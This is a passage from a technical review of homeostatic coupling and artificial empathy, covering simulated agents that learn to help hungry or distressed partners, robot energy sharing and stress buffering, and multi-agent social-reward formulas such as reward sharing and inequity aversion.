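$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\text{dec}_\theta(v_n) - s_n\big)^2.$$

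The Possessor then feeds the Partner's expression into the same network. The output is an estimate of the Partner's energy, $\tilde{s}$, and its square is an estimate of the Partner's drive. The coupled drive becomes

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,\tilde{s}^{\,2},$$

with $w = 0.5$ as before. If the Partner's energy is −0.5 and the decoder returns −0.45, the estimated drive is about 0.20 instead of 0.25, which is close enough to make feeding worthwhile.

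The Possessor learns which expressions go with hunger from its own records of hunger and the expression it showed at the time, so nobody has to label the training data. But a Possessor that feeds itself well spends nearly all its time near its set point and collects few examples of severe hunger, the condition it most needs to recognise in its Partner. Early training probably helps, because an incompetent Possessor often goes hungry.

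Expressions and energy levels recorded from any agent with the same encoder would train the same decoder. Yoshida and Man did not compare such recordings with the agent's own states as training data, so their experiment shows that an agent can use its own states as a template for understanding others, as the 2023 essay proposed, but not that it has to.

### Results in the grid

Yoshida and Man tested the self-decoder in the food-sharing task and in the grid, where the Possessor has to carry food to a Partner that cannot move. The Possessor could observe its Partner in two forms, either as the five raw numbers or as the decoder's estimate of energy. For comparison, some Possessors had a decoder that kept its random starting weights. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the grid, with 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs:

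| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Cognitive empathy again produced no help, and all four averages are close to the survival time of an unfed Partner. (The two figures for raw expression describe the same design, since the decoder has no role in it, so the gap of 12 steps is chance.)

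With full empathy and a trained decoder, it made no significant difference whether the Possessor observed raw or decoded expressions. The network that chooses actions can evidently learn to use the five raw numbers directly. The decoder matters because it estimates the Partner's drive, and the reward for helping depends on that estimate. In the affective condition that is its only use, so after training the Possessor delivers food without reading its Partner's expression.

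Training the decoder clearly helped the full-empathy agents, whose survival more than doubled. The evidence that it helped the affective agents is weaker, because the two intervals overlap heavily and a difference of about 500 steps could easily be due to chance.

### Why an untrained decoder partly worked

When Possessors used an untrained decoder, which estimates the Partner's energy arbitrarily, their Partners still survived three to five times as long as a Partner that is never fed. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and say that further experiments are needed to explain it.

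An interval of ±802 over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps, which is larger than the average of 1,125. Since no run can last fewer than zero steps, the most likely pattern is many short runs and a few very long ones. Some random decoders apparently worked well and others failed completely.

Inaccurate estimates of the Partner's drive may still be good enough to keep the Partner alive. The Possessor learns to move its Partner towards whatever energy level gives the lowest estimated drive. If that level is well inside the survivable range of −1 to 1, the Possessor will keep the Partner alive, even if every estimate is wrong. If it is outside the range, the Possessor will learn to starve or overfeed its Partner.

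The networks' starting biases may also have helped an untrained decoder. A bias is a constant that each layer of a network usually adds, and programmers often set it to zero at the start. The paper does not give the starting biases, but if Yoshida and Man set them to zero in both networks, an energy of zero would produce an expression of five zeros, which even an untrained decoder would turn back into zero. The estimated drive would then be lowest exactly at the Partner's set point, though it might rise very slowly on either side, which would make the coupling weak.

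In the food-sharing task, an untrained decoder did not help. Yoshida and Man suspect that the grid's continuous energy levels explain the difference. The food-sharing task has only two levels, so there is no intermediate level to settle at, and a random decoder either gives hunger the higher drive or doesn't. But some random decoders should have given hunger the higher drive by chance, so the explanation is incomplete.

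### When expressions differ

The method depends on the two agents expressing hunger in the same way. Suppose, for simplicity, that an expression is a single number. The Possessor's expression is twice its energy, so it learns to halve any expression it observes. The Partner's body adds 0.8 to the same signal:

| Partner's energy | Partner's expression | Decoded energy | Estimated drive | True drive |
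|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The Possessor will treat an energy of −0.4 as ideal. It will feed the Partner up to that level and then stop, because another meal would raise the estimated drive. The Partner will be permanently hungry but will stay alive, so the problem could not be detected from the length of the run.

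If the Partner's body added 2.4 instead, the Possessor would try to bring the Partner's energy to −1.2. The Partner would starve at −1, while still appearing slightly overfed. Its death would hardly affect the Possessor's reward, because the final drive is treated as lasting forever after a run ends, and the estimated drive at death is only 0.04.

A complete reversal would do no harm in this case. If the Partner's expression were *minus* twice its energy, the decoder would confuse hunger with overfeeding, but the square of the estimate would still be correct, so feeding a hungry Partner would lower the estimated drive, as it should.

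None of these errors would correct itself. The decoder trains only on the Possessor's own body, so it can become perfectly accurate about the Possessor while remaining wrong about the Partner. (A partner might also send a false signal on purpose, which a later section covers.)

### Learning what pain looks like

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built several models in which an agent learns from its own misfortunes to recognise another's. The earliest of the three discussed here appears in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022). This model uses a *spiking neural network*, whose units send brief pulses as nerve cells do. The connection between two units grows stronger when one regularly fires just before the other.

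The agent explores a small grid and predicts where each move will take it. If it hits a dangerous object, its controls reverse, so that a command to go right takes it left. The prediction fails, and the error represents pain in the model. The agent then turns from green to red and perceives its own colour change. After 100 repetitions, the units that respond to red have become linked to the units that are active when the agent turns red. Those units connect to its pain units, so another agent's red colour can now activate them.

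The researchers then put the trained agent in a safe area beside a switch, with a second agent in a danger zone. When the second agent gets hurt and turns red, the first agent's pain units fire. The first agent eventually touches the switch by accident, which opens a passage. The second agent escapes and turns green, and the first agent's pain units stop firing. The learning algorithm counts this as a reward, so the first agent learns to go straight to the switch.

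The model also has units that guard against confusing self and other. They fire when the agent expresses its own pain but not when it observes another's, so the agent does not turn red when it sees another in pain. The self-decoder makes this distinction more simply, by calculating the agent's own drive and the other's separately.

Feng and colleagues set the links from pain to its expression in advance, so these links play the same role as Yoshida and Man's fixed encoder. The agent learns only the reverse links, from expression to pain. There is also much less to decode, because an agent is either in pain or not, and is either red or green. The paper illustrates a rescue but reports no success rate.

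Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, added a conflict of interest. The helper earns ten points for reaching its own goal and loses one for every step, so a detour to help is costly. The partner's inferred distress enters both the helper's observations and its reward, as in full empathy. Zhao and colleagues could also suppress some of the helper's pain units, which works much like lowering the coupling weight:

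| Firing rate of the helper's pain units | Episodes with help, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 70% | 5 to 9 |
| 45% | 3 to 6 |
| 10% | 0 |

Help began only when relieving the shared distress was worth about nine points, nearly as much as the helper's own goal. The researchers deliberately gave this relief a large weight, on the principle that an agent should never be indifferent to others in distress. The priority on helping therefore comes from the designers as well as from the link between the agents.

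In another of their experiments, three agents decided whether to clear ten snowdrifts. Each clearance gave every agent six points but took four from the one that did the work. Fully empathic agents cleared 8.5 drifts on average when they could see the whole 8 × 8 grid and 6.8 when they could see only the 3 × 3 area around them, since an agent cannot respond to distress outside its view. But agents at half the empathy level cleared more drifts with a 5 × 5 view than with a full one, 6.0 against 4.6. Zhao and colleagues suggest that with a full view these agents relied too much on others to do the work.

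In both models, the programmers made red mean pain in every agent. When Zhao and colleagues moved to a pair of physical robots, they still fed the observing robot the other's joint signals instead of having it recognise the injury by sight.

### Judging the situation instead of the expression

The group's third model does not use expressions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its task on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal. Another character may be trapped in one of the vats, and the agent can smash any vat next to it.

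While exploring, the agent sometimes enters a vat itself and remains stuck until the episode ends. It learns how good each situation is under many randomly generated reward functions. Being stuck is bad under nearly all of them, because a trapped agent can collect very little of anything. The agent then applies these values to the other character's position. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ under the $i$-th reward function, the reward for helping is

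$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_i(s^{\text{other}},a) - Q_i(s^{\text{other}},\varnothing)\big),$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Smashing the vat improves the other character's prospects, so it earns a reward.

Tong and colleagues reported rescue rates of at least 99.5% in all four layouts with a person trapped in a vat. An agent that pursued only its goal rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes in the layout where the vat blocked its route, but in no more than 3.5% in the other three. A separate penalty for damage kept the full model from smashing most empty vats. These results came mainly from an ordinary neural network, though a spiking version also performed well.

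Using random rewards avoids assuming that the other character shares the agent's goal. The agent values something on the other's behalf that is closer to empowerment, the measure of open options discussed earlier, than to a bodily need. Tong and colleagues call this *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about another's mental states, but in this report's terms it acts as a coupling because the estimate goes into the agent's reward.

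This method can also misjudge need. An agent using it would rescue someone hiding in a vat on purpose as if they were drowning, but would not help an injured person standing in the open. A system that used both expression and situation could catch some of these errors.

### Shared units in small networks

If an agent learns about others from its own experience, one might expect parts of its network to respond to both its own distress and its partner's. *Mirror neurons* in monkeys behave similarly, responding both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another do so. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Wyrick (2025) looked for network units that respond in this way.

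Wyrick used a simple game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, travel together. A character that runs out of energy gets stuck and holds up the other, so helping benefits both. Wyrick generated about six million game states, labelled each with a nearly optimal action for Frog from a set of four that included "help", and trained small networks to reproduce the labels. The networks therefore learned when to help from labelled examples, without any drive or reward.

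One network, with 17 units in its first layer, chose the labelled action 92% of the time. Four of those units were more active when either character was in distress. The activity of one of these four averaged 0.003 when neither character was in distress, 0.039 when Toad was and 0.129 when both were.

This is reasonable evidence that a small network can develop units that respond to either character's distress. But the game marks distress with the digit 9 for both characters, so a unit that only detected 9s would behave the same way without representing self or other. Two 9s would also activate it more strongly than one would.

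The connections to later layers also weaken the link with empathy. The four shared units feed mainly into a unit that makes Frog leap ahead, which Wyrick interprets as self-protection. Of the two units that promote helping, one gets no positive input from the shared units. The other gets some, but its strongest input comes from a unit that responds specifically to Toad's distress. Wyrick nevertheless concludes that the network "has modeled another's distress as if it were its own".

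Activity and connection strengths can suggest what a unit does, but they don't show that helping depends on it. Testing that would require switching off the shared units to see whether Frog stops helping, as Sanyal did with the coupling channel. In Wyrick's training curve, the index of shared activity also peaks early and then declines while the network continues to improve, so good play doesn't seem to depend on a high level of shared activity.

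### What inference about people would require

A robot cannot learn what human pain looks like from its own body, because its own needs, such as a low battery, don't produce human expressions such as a grimace. *Beyond Tasks* (2026), a proposal for robots with animal-like behaviour, lists facial expressions, body movement, speech and physiological measurements as signals a robot could use instead. To interpret them, the robot needs labels from people, such as patients' reports of how they feel. Feng and colleagues criticise this approach for treating emotion as "a mere label" with no internal state behind it. Homeostatic coupling could supply the internal state, but the robot would still need people to provide the labels.

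Human signals are also much more ambiguous. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, five visible numbers depend on one hidden number, the energy level, so each level almost certainly has a unique expression. A person's face reflects many hidden conditions at once, and someone can smile politely in the same way whether they are comfortable or in severe pain.

Ambiguous expressions would make a self-decoder underestimate need. Suppose an expression occurs equally often at energies of 0 and −0.8. The guess with the smallest average squared error is −0.4, which gives an estimated drive of 0.16. The true drives are 0 and 0.64, which average 0.32, so the agent would give the person half the weight the designer intended. A better system would estimate how likely each energy level is, calculate the drive for each, and take the weighted average.

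Even correctly reading someone's emotion doesn't reveal what they need. In the simulations, hunger has one cause and food always relieves it, but a patient who grimaces during exercises after a hip operation might need a rest, a different exercise or encouragement to continue. A robot that treated the grimace as a deviation from a set point would try to end the exercise, although the patient may have decided that the exercise is worth the pain. To respond well, a robot would have to infer the cause of the distress, what the patient wants, and which of its actions would help.

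A coupled robot would also need some way to discover its mistakes. *SENSE-7* (2025), a scheme for measuring perceived empathy in conversations with AI, measures whether users feel that the system understands their emotions, regardless of any inner resonance in the machine. Its advantage is that it relies on the judgment of the person concerned. But a patient can feel well understood by a machine that does not relieve their hip pain. A test of a coupled robot would have to compare the robot's estimate with the patient's own account, and then check whether its help left the patient better off.

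## Robot studies of regulated bodies and shared energy

The 2023 essay proposed vulnerability and empathy for robots, but nearly all the evidence so far comes from simulated agents. A robot is homeostatically coupled to a companion only if the companion's low battery raises the robot's own drive. Work on robots and robot-like bodies includes several arrangements that resemble this coupling but don't meet that condition. For example, a programmed rule may make a robot recharge any other robot whose battery is low, or a companion's presence may reduce a robot's stress whatever condition the companion is in.

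An experimenter could tell these three robots apart by swapping the companion's charged battery for a half-empty one. The coupled robot's drive would rise. The robot that is calmed by company would stay as calm as before, and the rule-following robot would act only if the new charge was below its threshold.

### Recharging another robot by rule

Ants and bees pass food from mouth to mouth, which biologists call *trophallaxis*, and roboticists use the same word for robots recharging one another. The simplest design needs only charge thresholds. For example, a robot with more than 70% charge could dock with any robot below 20% and transfer power until their levels match. The donor doesn't need a drive, learning or a model of the other robot.

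Engineers have good reason to prefer such a rule, since they can work out in advance what the robots will do. But coupling might cover more cases. If a robot can also tow its companion or clear a path to the charger, coupling gives it a reason to do so, whereas a designer would have to add each behavior to the rule.

A robot also loses more by sharing charge than Yoshida and Man's Possessor loses by passing food, because the Possessor's meals come from an outside supply. Recharging another robot drains the donor's own battery, and some of the energy is lost as heat.

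Suppose a full battery is the set point, drive is the square of the shortfall, and the coupling weight is 0.5. The donor has 90% charge and its partner 40%. The donor sends 10 percentage points, of which 8 arrive. Its own drive rises from 0.01 to 0.04, while the partner's falls from 0.36 to 0.27. Multiplied by the coupling weight, the partner's improvement is about 0.045, which is more than the donor's loss of 0.03, so the donor should share.

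If the donor first has to use 5 points of charge to reach its partner, its loss grows to about 0.053, and it does better by staying where it is. Changing the size of the transfer wouldn't make the trip worthwhile. This calculation covers only one step, so a donor that planned further ahead and could soon recharge might still go.

### Companions that reduce stress

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) defines *social buffering* as the weakening of an animal's bodily stress response when a particular partner is present. In *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents*, Khan and Cañamero (2022) tested a version of this effect in a simulation of six agents searching for food in a square field.

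Each agent had two needs, energy and social contact, and both fell by 0.003 per step at normal walking speed. An agent died if its energy reached zero. Agents could eat, or touch another agent by grooming or attacking it.

Two simulated hormones adjusted this behaviour. *Cortisol* rose when an agent's needs were unmet and it could see little food or friendly company. It made the agent move faster, and at its maximum it doubled the rate of energy loss. Once cortisol passed a threshold called the *stress tolerance*, the agent might attack instead of grooming. Grooming released *oxytocin* in both agents. Oxytocin made an agent value its bonded partners more, and in one version of the model it also changed the agent's stress tolerance.

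Three of the six agents shared bonds. Khan and Cañamero ran each condition 20 times, for up to 15,000 steps, with food that was constant, changed gradually or changed suddenly. Agents in which oxytocin both changed stress tolerance and raised the value of partners lived longer than agents in which it only raised the value of partners, by 20–70% with constant food, 56–75% with gradual changes and 37–72% with sudden ones. They also did better than a control group without oxytocin effects. Khan and Cañamero had expected the change in stress tolerance to matter less than the change in how agents valued their partners, but it mattered more.

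It is less clear why it helped. The default tolerance was 0.5, and the bonded agents' average was often lower:

| Social ranks of the bonded agents (1 is highest) | Constant food | Gradual changes | Sudden changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 6 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In six of the nine conditions, the supposed buffer left bonded agents easier to stress than agents without bonds. The averages for the group ranked 1, 2 and 6 also don't fit the published formula, which gives a tolerance of 0.53 to 0.57 at that group's reported oxytocin levels. The longer lives may be real, but a higher tolerance for stress doesn't straightforwardly explain them.

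None of this is homeostatic coupling. An agent grooms to meet its own need for social contact, and it chooses a partner by rank and bond. The partner's hunger does not affect the decision, and the agent could not feed a hungry partner. Bonds also do not prevent aggression. When the three lowest-ranked agents shared bonds, they attacked only one another.

Stress spreads between these agents through aggression. The more cortisol an attacker has, the harder it strikes, and the more its victim's cortisol rises. The victim's internal state therefore depends on the attacker's, as in emotional contagion. The victim's program still selects actions only to meet its own energy and social needs, so the victim never grooms the attacker in order to relieve the stress they share. Distress that spreads between agents leads to help only if an agent can lower its own distress by helping and its program can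 learn that helping has this effect.

Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, extended the simulation by letting stress move an agent's set point for energy. This is a form of *allostasis*, in which a body adjusts its targets to suit the conditions it expects. Khan compared agents with fixed set points, agents whose energy set point fell as their cortisol rose, and agents with both this adjustment and the social buffer. Over 24 runs per condition, the last group lived on average about 29% longer than agents with fixed set points and 19% longer than those with only the adjustable set point. The simulation did not include the wear and tear that, as Khan acknowledges, such adjustments cause in a real body.

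A movable set point would make a coupled partner misjudge an agent's need. In Khan's model, a rise of 0.1 in cortisol lowers the energy set point from 0.7 to 0.5. If an agent's energy is 0.4, its shortfall drops from 0.3 to 0.1, and its squared drive from 0.09 to 0.01. A partner coupled to that drive would register one-ninth of the earlier need, although the agent is just as close to starving. A designer could avoid this by coupling the partner to the agent's energy level, measured against a fixed standard.

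### Sensors for damage and pain

In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics*, Asada (2019) proposed building empathy in robots from an artificial pain system. A robot would first learn from its own injuries which situations hurt and which actions bring relief. A mirror system would then let another's injury activate the parts of the robot's pain system that make pain unpleasant. The robot would recall a similar experience and act to reduce the other's pain.

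This is close to homeostatic coupling, but it is only a proposal. The hardware Asada reports is a soft touch sensor, a silicone cylinder containing a disc with iron particles. Pressure moves the disc, and four coils beneath it detect the movement. A hammer blow produced a sharper signal than a rubbing finger, so the two could be distinguished. Asada also describes earlier work by Kuehn and Haddadin, who simulated nerve signals in a three-layer skin and then gave a real robot reflexes for avoiding harmful contact. Their aim was safety around people, and they did not address empathy.

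Asada's group later connected touch sensors to Affetto, a robot built to look like a child's head. The robot can respond to a painful blow with a facial expression. In Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain*, Damasio called this "a device for communication of the machine to a human" and distinguished it from a robot that computes some kind of internal experience.

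In his objection, Damasio identifies a part that Affetto lacks, whatever one thinks about experience. A signal can go from the robot's skin to its face without disturbing any variable that it regulates. Affetto has something like the encoder in Yoshida and Man's simulation, which turns an internal state into an expression, but coupling also requires a drive that another agent's expression can raise.

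Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada gives no empirical evidence that an implanted nervous system would make a robot feel pain, or that the robot would then become aware of other people's suffering. The objection is fair, though Asada calls the proposal a working hypothesis and says that producing moral behaviour is "a story of fantasy" for now. An engineer could test the coupling by checking whether damage to another agent changes the robot's regulated variables and whether the robot then helps. This test would not require settling whether the robot feels anything.

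Asada's wider programme, *cognitive developmental robotics*, models how infants develop in order to give robots similar abilities. One of these models, by Watanabe and colleagues, suggests how a robot might learn to read human faces, which it cannot do from its own body alone. The model is based on the way parents often imitate their baby's expressions. A virtual robot learns to link its own emotional states to the face its caregiver makes in response. The robot starts with only pleasure and displeasure and gradually distinguishes states such as happiness, surprise and anger.

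The caregiver's expressions thus serve as labels for the robot's states, without manual annotation. But a caregiver who grimaces in sympathy with a damaged robot may not look like a patient in pain, so the robot would still need to check what it has learned against real patients.

### Robots that make way for others

Matsumura and colleagues built empathy into the navigation of mobile robots in *Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents* (2024). In *active inference*, an agent scores each possible course of action by its *expected free energy*, a cost that is low when the predicted results suit the agent's preferences and reduce its uncertainty. According to Albarracin and colleagues, the robot reuses its own model to simulate another agent's point of view and can then choose movements that lower that agent's expected cost.

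With two agents, the empathic one travelled 8.2% further than an agent using standard active inference. The other agent's journey became 13.7% shorter, and the gap between them grew by 25.8%. If both journeys would otherwise have been equally long and only distance mattered, a robot would take this detour at any coupling weight above about 0.6. The study's abstract does not specify whether the robots were physical or simulated, so these figures are not clear evidence of how physical robots would behave.

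This method resembles coupling because the empathic agent weighs the other's cost in its own decisions. But the cost is that of a route, and neither robot has to keep a declining internal variable within limits. The empathic agent also behaved more socially among altruistic agents and less so among selfish ones, which suggests that it was responding to others' behavior as well as their needs.

Siwek, Żywica and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of an Artificially Empathetic Robot Swarm*, focused on cognitive empathy because they saw no significant use for emotional empathy in robots that have no emotions. Each robot compares another's state with states it remembers, and uses the rewards that followed those remembered states to decide whether to pursue its own local goal or cooperate. They tested the method in simulation and built two versions of a physical robot for later experiments.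 Unlike Yoshida and Man's Possessor, the robots all work towards a common goal, so each already has a reason to help once it recognises that help would be useful.

### What a physical body would add

Feng and colleagues suggest applying their prediction-error model of pain to a robot's cameras and joint sensors. In their simulation, any error above zero counts as pain, which works because an undamaged agent moves exactly as predicted and a damaged one ends up at least one square off. A physical robot is never exactly where it predicted, so by the same rule it would always be in pain. A higher threshold would solve this problem, but it might also hide the slow wear of a joint.

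Noise also makes it harder to learn that helping works. Suppose a partner's energy is −0.5, and a meal of 0.1 would lower its drive from 0.25 to 0.16. If the robot's reading of that energy can be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, it could estimate the drive before the meal as anywhere from 0.16 to 0.36. One bad reading could hide the benefit of the meal, so the robot would need to learn from many more meals.

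Training also takes much longer on hardware. Yoshida and Man's grid agents trained for a million steps. At one step per second, a physical robot would need almost twelve days, and 20 training runs would take about 230 days. If the learner never improved, about 3,000 partners would also starve in a million steps, and the simulation replaces each one at no cost.

Christov-Moore and colleagues measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it. Taking the lid off a glass jar is much easier to reverse than smashing the jar. By this measure, a flat battery is usually a minor problem if somebody can recharge it, but a burnt-out motor is much worse. A robot that learns by trial and error could cause both, so engineers would probably train it in simulation first. However, Siwek and colleagues warn that software cannot reliably reproduce communication errors and hardware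 failures, which matter a great deal when robots depend on one another's signals.

None of these studies shows a physical robot learning to give up its own energy because another's shortage raises its drive. In Zhao and colleagues' pair of physical robots, one received the other's joint signals directly, so it did not have to read the other's condition from the outside.

A hardware test would need only two small robots and a charger that one of them cannot reach. The experimenter could train the other robot with and without coupling, and record both robots' battery levels as well as how long the pair keeps running. A third version should share power according to a fixed threshold. If this rule kept the stranded robot charged just as well, coupling would have no practical advantage in that task, and the experimenter would need to add a problem that the rule's designer had not foreseen.

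## Comparison with other social rewards

Homeostatic coupling is one of several ways to make an agent's reward depend on how other agents are doing. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn in the same environment, have tried many such *social rewards*, mostly in *social dilemmas*. These are games in which each agent does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all the agents are selfish. In one standard game, Clean Up, agents collect apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. In another, Harvest, apples regrow only near unpicked apples. Each apple earns one point, however many the agent has already eaten, so these agents never get hungry or full.

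The other players in these games can return a favour, unlike the Partner in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task. The task is therefore a useful test of whether a social reward depends on others' needs or only on what they can do for the agent.

### Sharing a partner's reward

The simplest social reward gives an agent part of its partner's. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used

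$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is the agent's own reward, $R_j$ is its partner's, and $\alpha$ is the partner's share of the total weight. In a Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts alone does badly, while gathering mushrooms is always safe. Selfish learners tend to end up gathering mushrooms. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that if either player is prosocial enough, both will learn to hunt. In simulated pairs, one agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ worked almost as well as two. In groups of five, it mattered who played with whom. One prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could make a large difference, but even several might not help when everyone played with everyone.

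Yoshida and Man's coupled drive is a special case of this formula, with $\alpha = 1/3$. Their shared reward measures a reduction in need instead of being a fixed number of points.

Coupling would go beyond reward sharing if the two agents' needs interacted. Suppose a designer entered the partner's hunger as a second need in the version of Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula where thirst makes food less rewarding. The partner's hunger would then make the helper's own meal less rewarding, which cannot happen when the designer adds two separate rewards.

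### One meal and two partners

Suppose a helper with a coupling weight of 0.5 has one meal to give away. One partner has an energy of −0.9 and will starve at −1, while another is comfortable at −0.1. The meal raises either partner's energy by 0.1. The table compares a helper that shares a fixed reward of one point per meal with one coupled to a squared drive, using Yoshida and Man's reward scale of 100. A third partner, already at its set point, is included for comparison:

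| Recipient's energy | Helper's gain, fixed reward | Helper's gain, squared drive |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The first helper has no reason to prefer the starving partner. The second gains 17 times as much by feeding that partner, and would lose by feeding the one that needs nothing.

This advantage comes from the shape of the drive, and a linear drive would not produce it. If the partners' own rewards were reductions in a squared drive, ordinary reward sharing would give the figures in the last column. A fair experiment would therefore have to vary the measure of need separately from the way the helper's reward includes it. No such experiment seems to have been published. Yoshida and Man compare only their own four conditions, and the standard games would need a declining energy level to show the difference.

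Another way to favour the worse-off is to share the logarithm of a partner's payoff. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, gave each of two players the objective

$$\log R_i + \alpha\log R_j.$$

One more point raises the logarithm of a partner's reward by 0.69 if the partner has one point, but by only 0.095 if it has ten. This difference affects cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 4 when both cooperate, and pays 5 to a lone defector and 1 to its victim. Under plain reward sharing, cooperation becomes stable when the weight on the partner's reward reaches 0.33. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the logarithmic version needs a weight of only 0.16, because the victim's loss is large relative to what it would have had. But a logarithm never stops rising, so a rich partner's next point always has some value, whereas a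 drive with a set point gives the helper a reason to stop once the partner reaches it.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) uses rewards like those of a squared drive, though it does not use the idea of homeostasis. A robot and a simulated human share a room with nine batteries. The first battery either of them collects is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. A squared drive with a set point of 10.5 batteries would produce exactly these rewards.

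The robot learns the value of its own situation and then imagines swapping places with the human. The learning target for its choices is

$$\sigma\big[r+\gamma\max_a Q(s',a)\big]+(1-\sigma)\,\gamma\max_a Q(s'_{\text{swap}},a),$$

where $\sigma$ is its selfishness, $r$ is the reward it has just received, $Q$ estimates future reward, and $s'_{\text{swap}}$ is the next situation with the two of them exchanged. The batteries were shared most equally at $\sigma = 0.5$. At 0.25, the robot ended up with fewer than the human.

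Combining this method with homeostatic rewards would make the helper score its partner's situation as better when the partner was hungry. The swapped term measures future reward, and when reward is a reduction in drive, a hungry agent beside a pile of food has far more reward to come than a full one. Yoshida and Man's coupling avoids this problem because it rewards the change in the partner's drive when the partner eats.

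### When concern can turn into envy

Some social rewards depend on how the agents compare with each other. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula from behavioural economics:

$$U_i = r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the penalty for having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for having more, which they compare to guilt. Since rewards arrive at different times, the agents compare running totals in which rewards count for less as they age.

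Guilt helped in Clean Up, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Envy helped in Harvest, where an agent could give up one point to fine another agent fifty points. One envious agent was enough to stop the group from stripping the orchard, but the fines used up much of the benefit. In a smaller game, envious agents pressed a button that took away a richer neighbour's apples, even though they gained none themselves.

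If the points stood for energy, a starving agent with this kind of envy could gain by making a less hungry partner worse off. A coupled helper with a positive weight has no such incentive, because its own drive rises whenever a hungry partner gets hungrier. Guilt disappears once two agents are equal, even if both are starving, whereas a coupled drive stays high until both have eaten.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target ratio between others' average reward, $\bar r_{-i}$, and its own. They expressed the ratio as an angle:

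$$U_i=r_i-k\,\Big|\theta_{\text{target}}-\arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\Big|.$$

The constant $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. A target of 0° means all the reward should go to the agent itself, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means all the reward should go to the others. This reward can also produce envy. If an agent with a target of 45° has three points and the others average five, it can reduce its penalty by taking points away from them.

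An angle also doesn't specify amounts. An agent with a target of 90° meets it perfectly when it has nothing and the others have one apple between them. Even so, high targets worked best. In Clean Up, populations with a uniform target of 45° earned almost nothing, and those with a uniform 90° earned 564 points per group on average. Populations with varied targets averaging 75° earned 1,939. In the uniform 90° populations, a few agents received most of the rewards.

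### What the helper has to know

Reward sharing, inequity aversion and target ratios all require the other agents' rewards, which a simulation can supply but a robot usually cannot observe. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, replaced them with estimates. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, and then applies the same model to what it observes of another agent:

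$$\hat r_{ij}=\hat R_i(o_j,a_j,o'_j).$$

Here $\hat R_i$ is agent $i$'s model of its own reward, applied to agent $j$'s observation, action and next observation. The estimate then goes into an ordinary social reward, such as inequity aversion.

In Clean Up and in Escape Room, where an agent must accept a penalty for pulling a lever so that others can leave, the best of these agents did as well as agents given the true rewards. With inequity aversion, they did better in Clean Up, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents given the true rewards collected more in total, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

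This method resembles Yoshida and Man's self-decoder and has a similar weakness. An agent that only cleans the river may stop getting apples and forget what they are worth. Mohamed and colleagues therefore stored each agent's rewarded experiences and trained on them repeatedly. A well-fed Possessor could store its early experiences of hunger in the same way, so its decoder would still recognise a starving Partner.

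Both methods assume that what is good for one agent is good for the other. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not.

A helper can avoid that assumption by leaving its partner more options. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to maximise

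$$\sum_t\gamma^t C(s_t),$$

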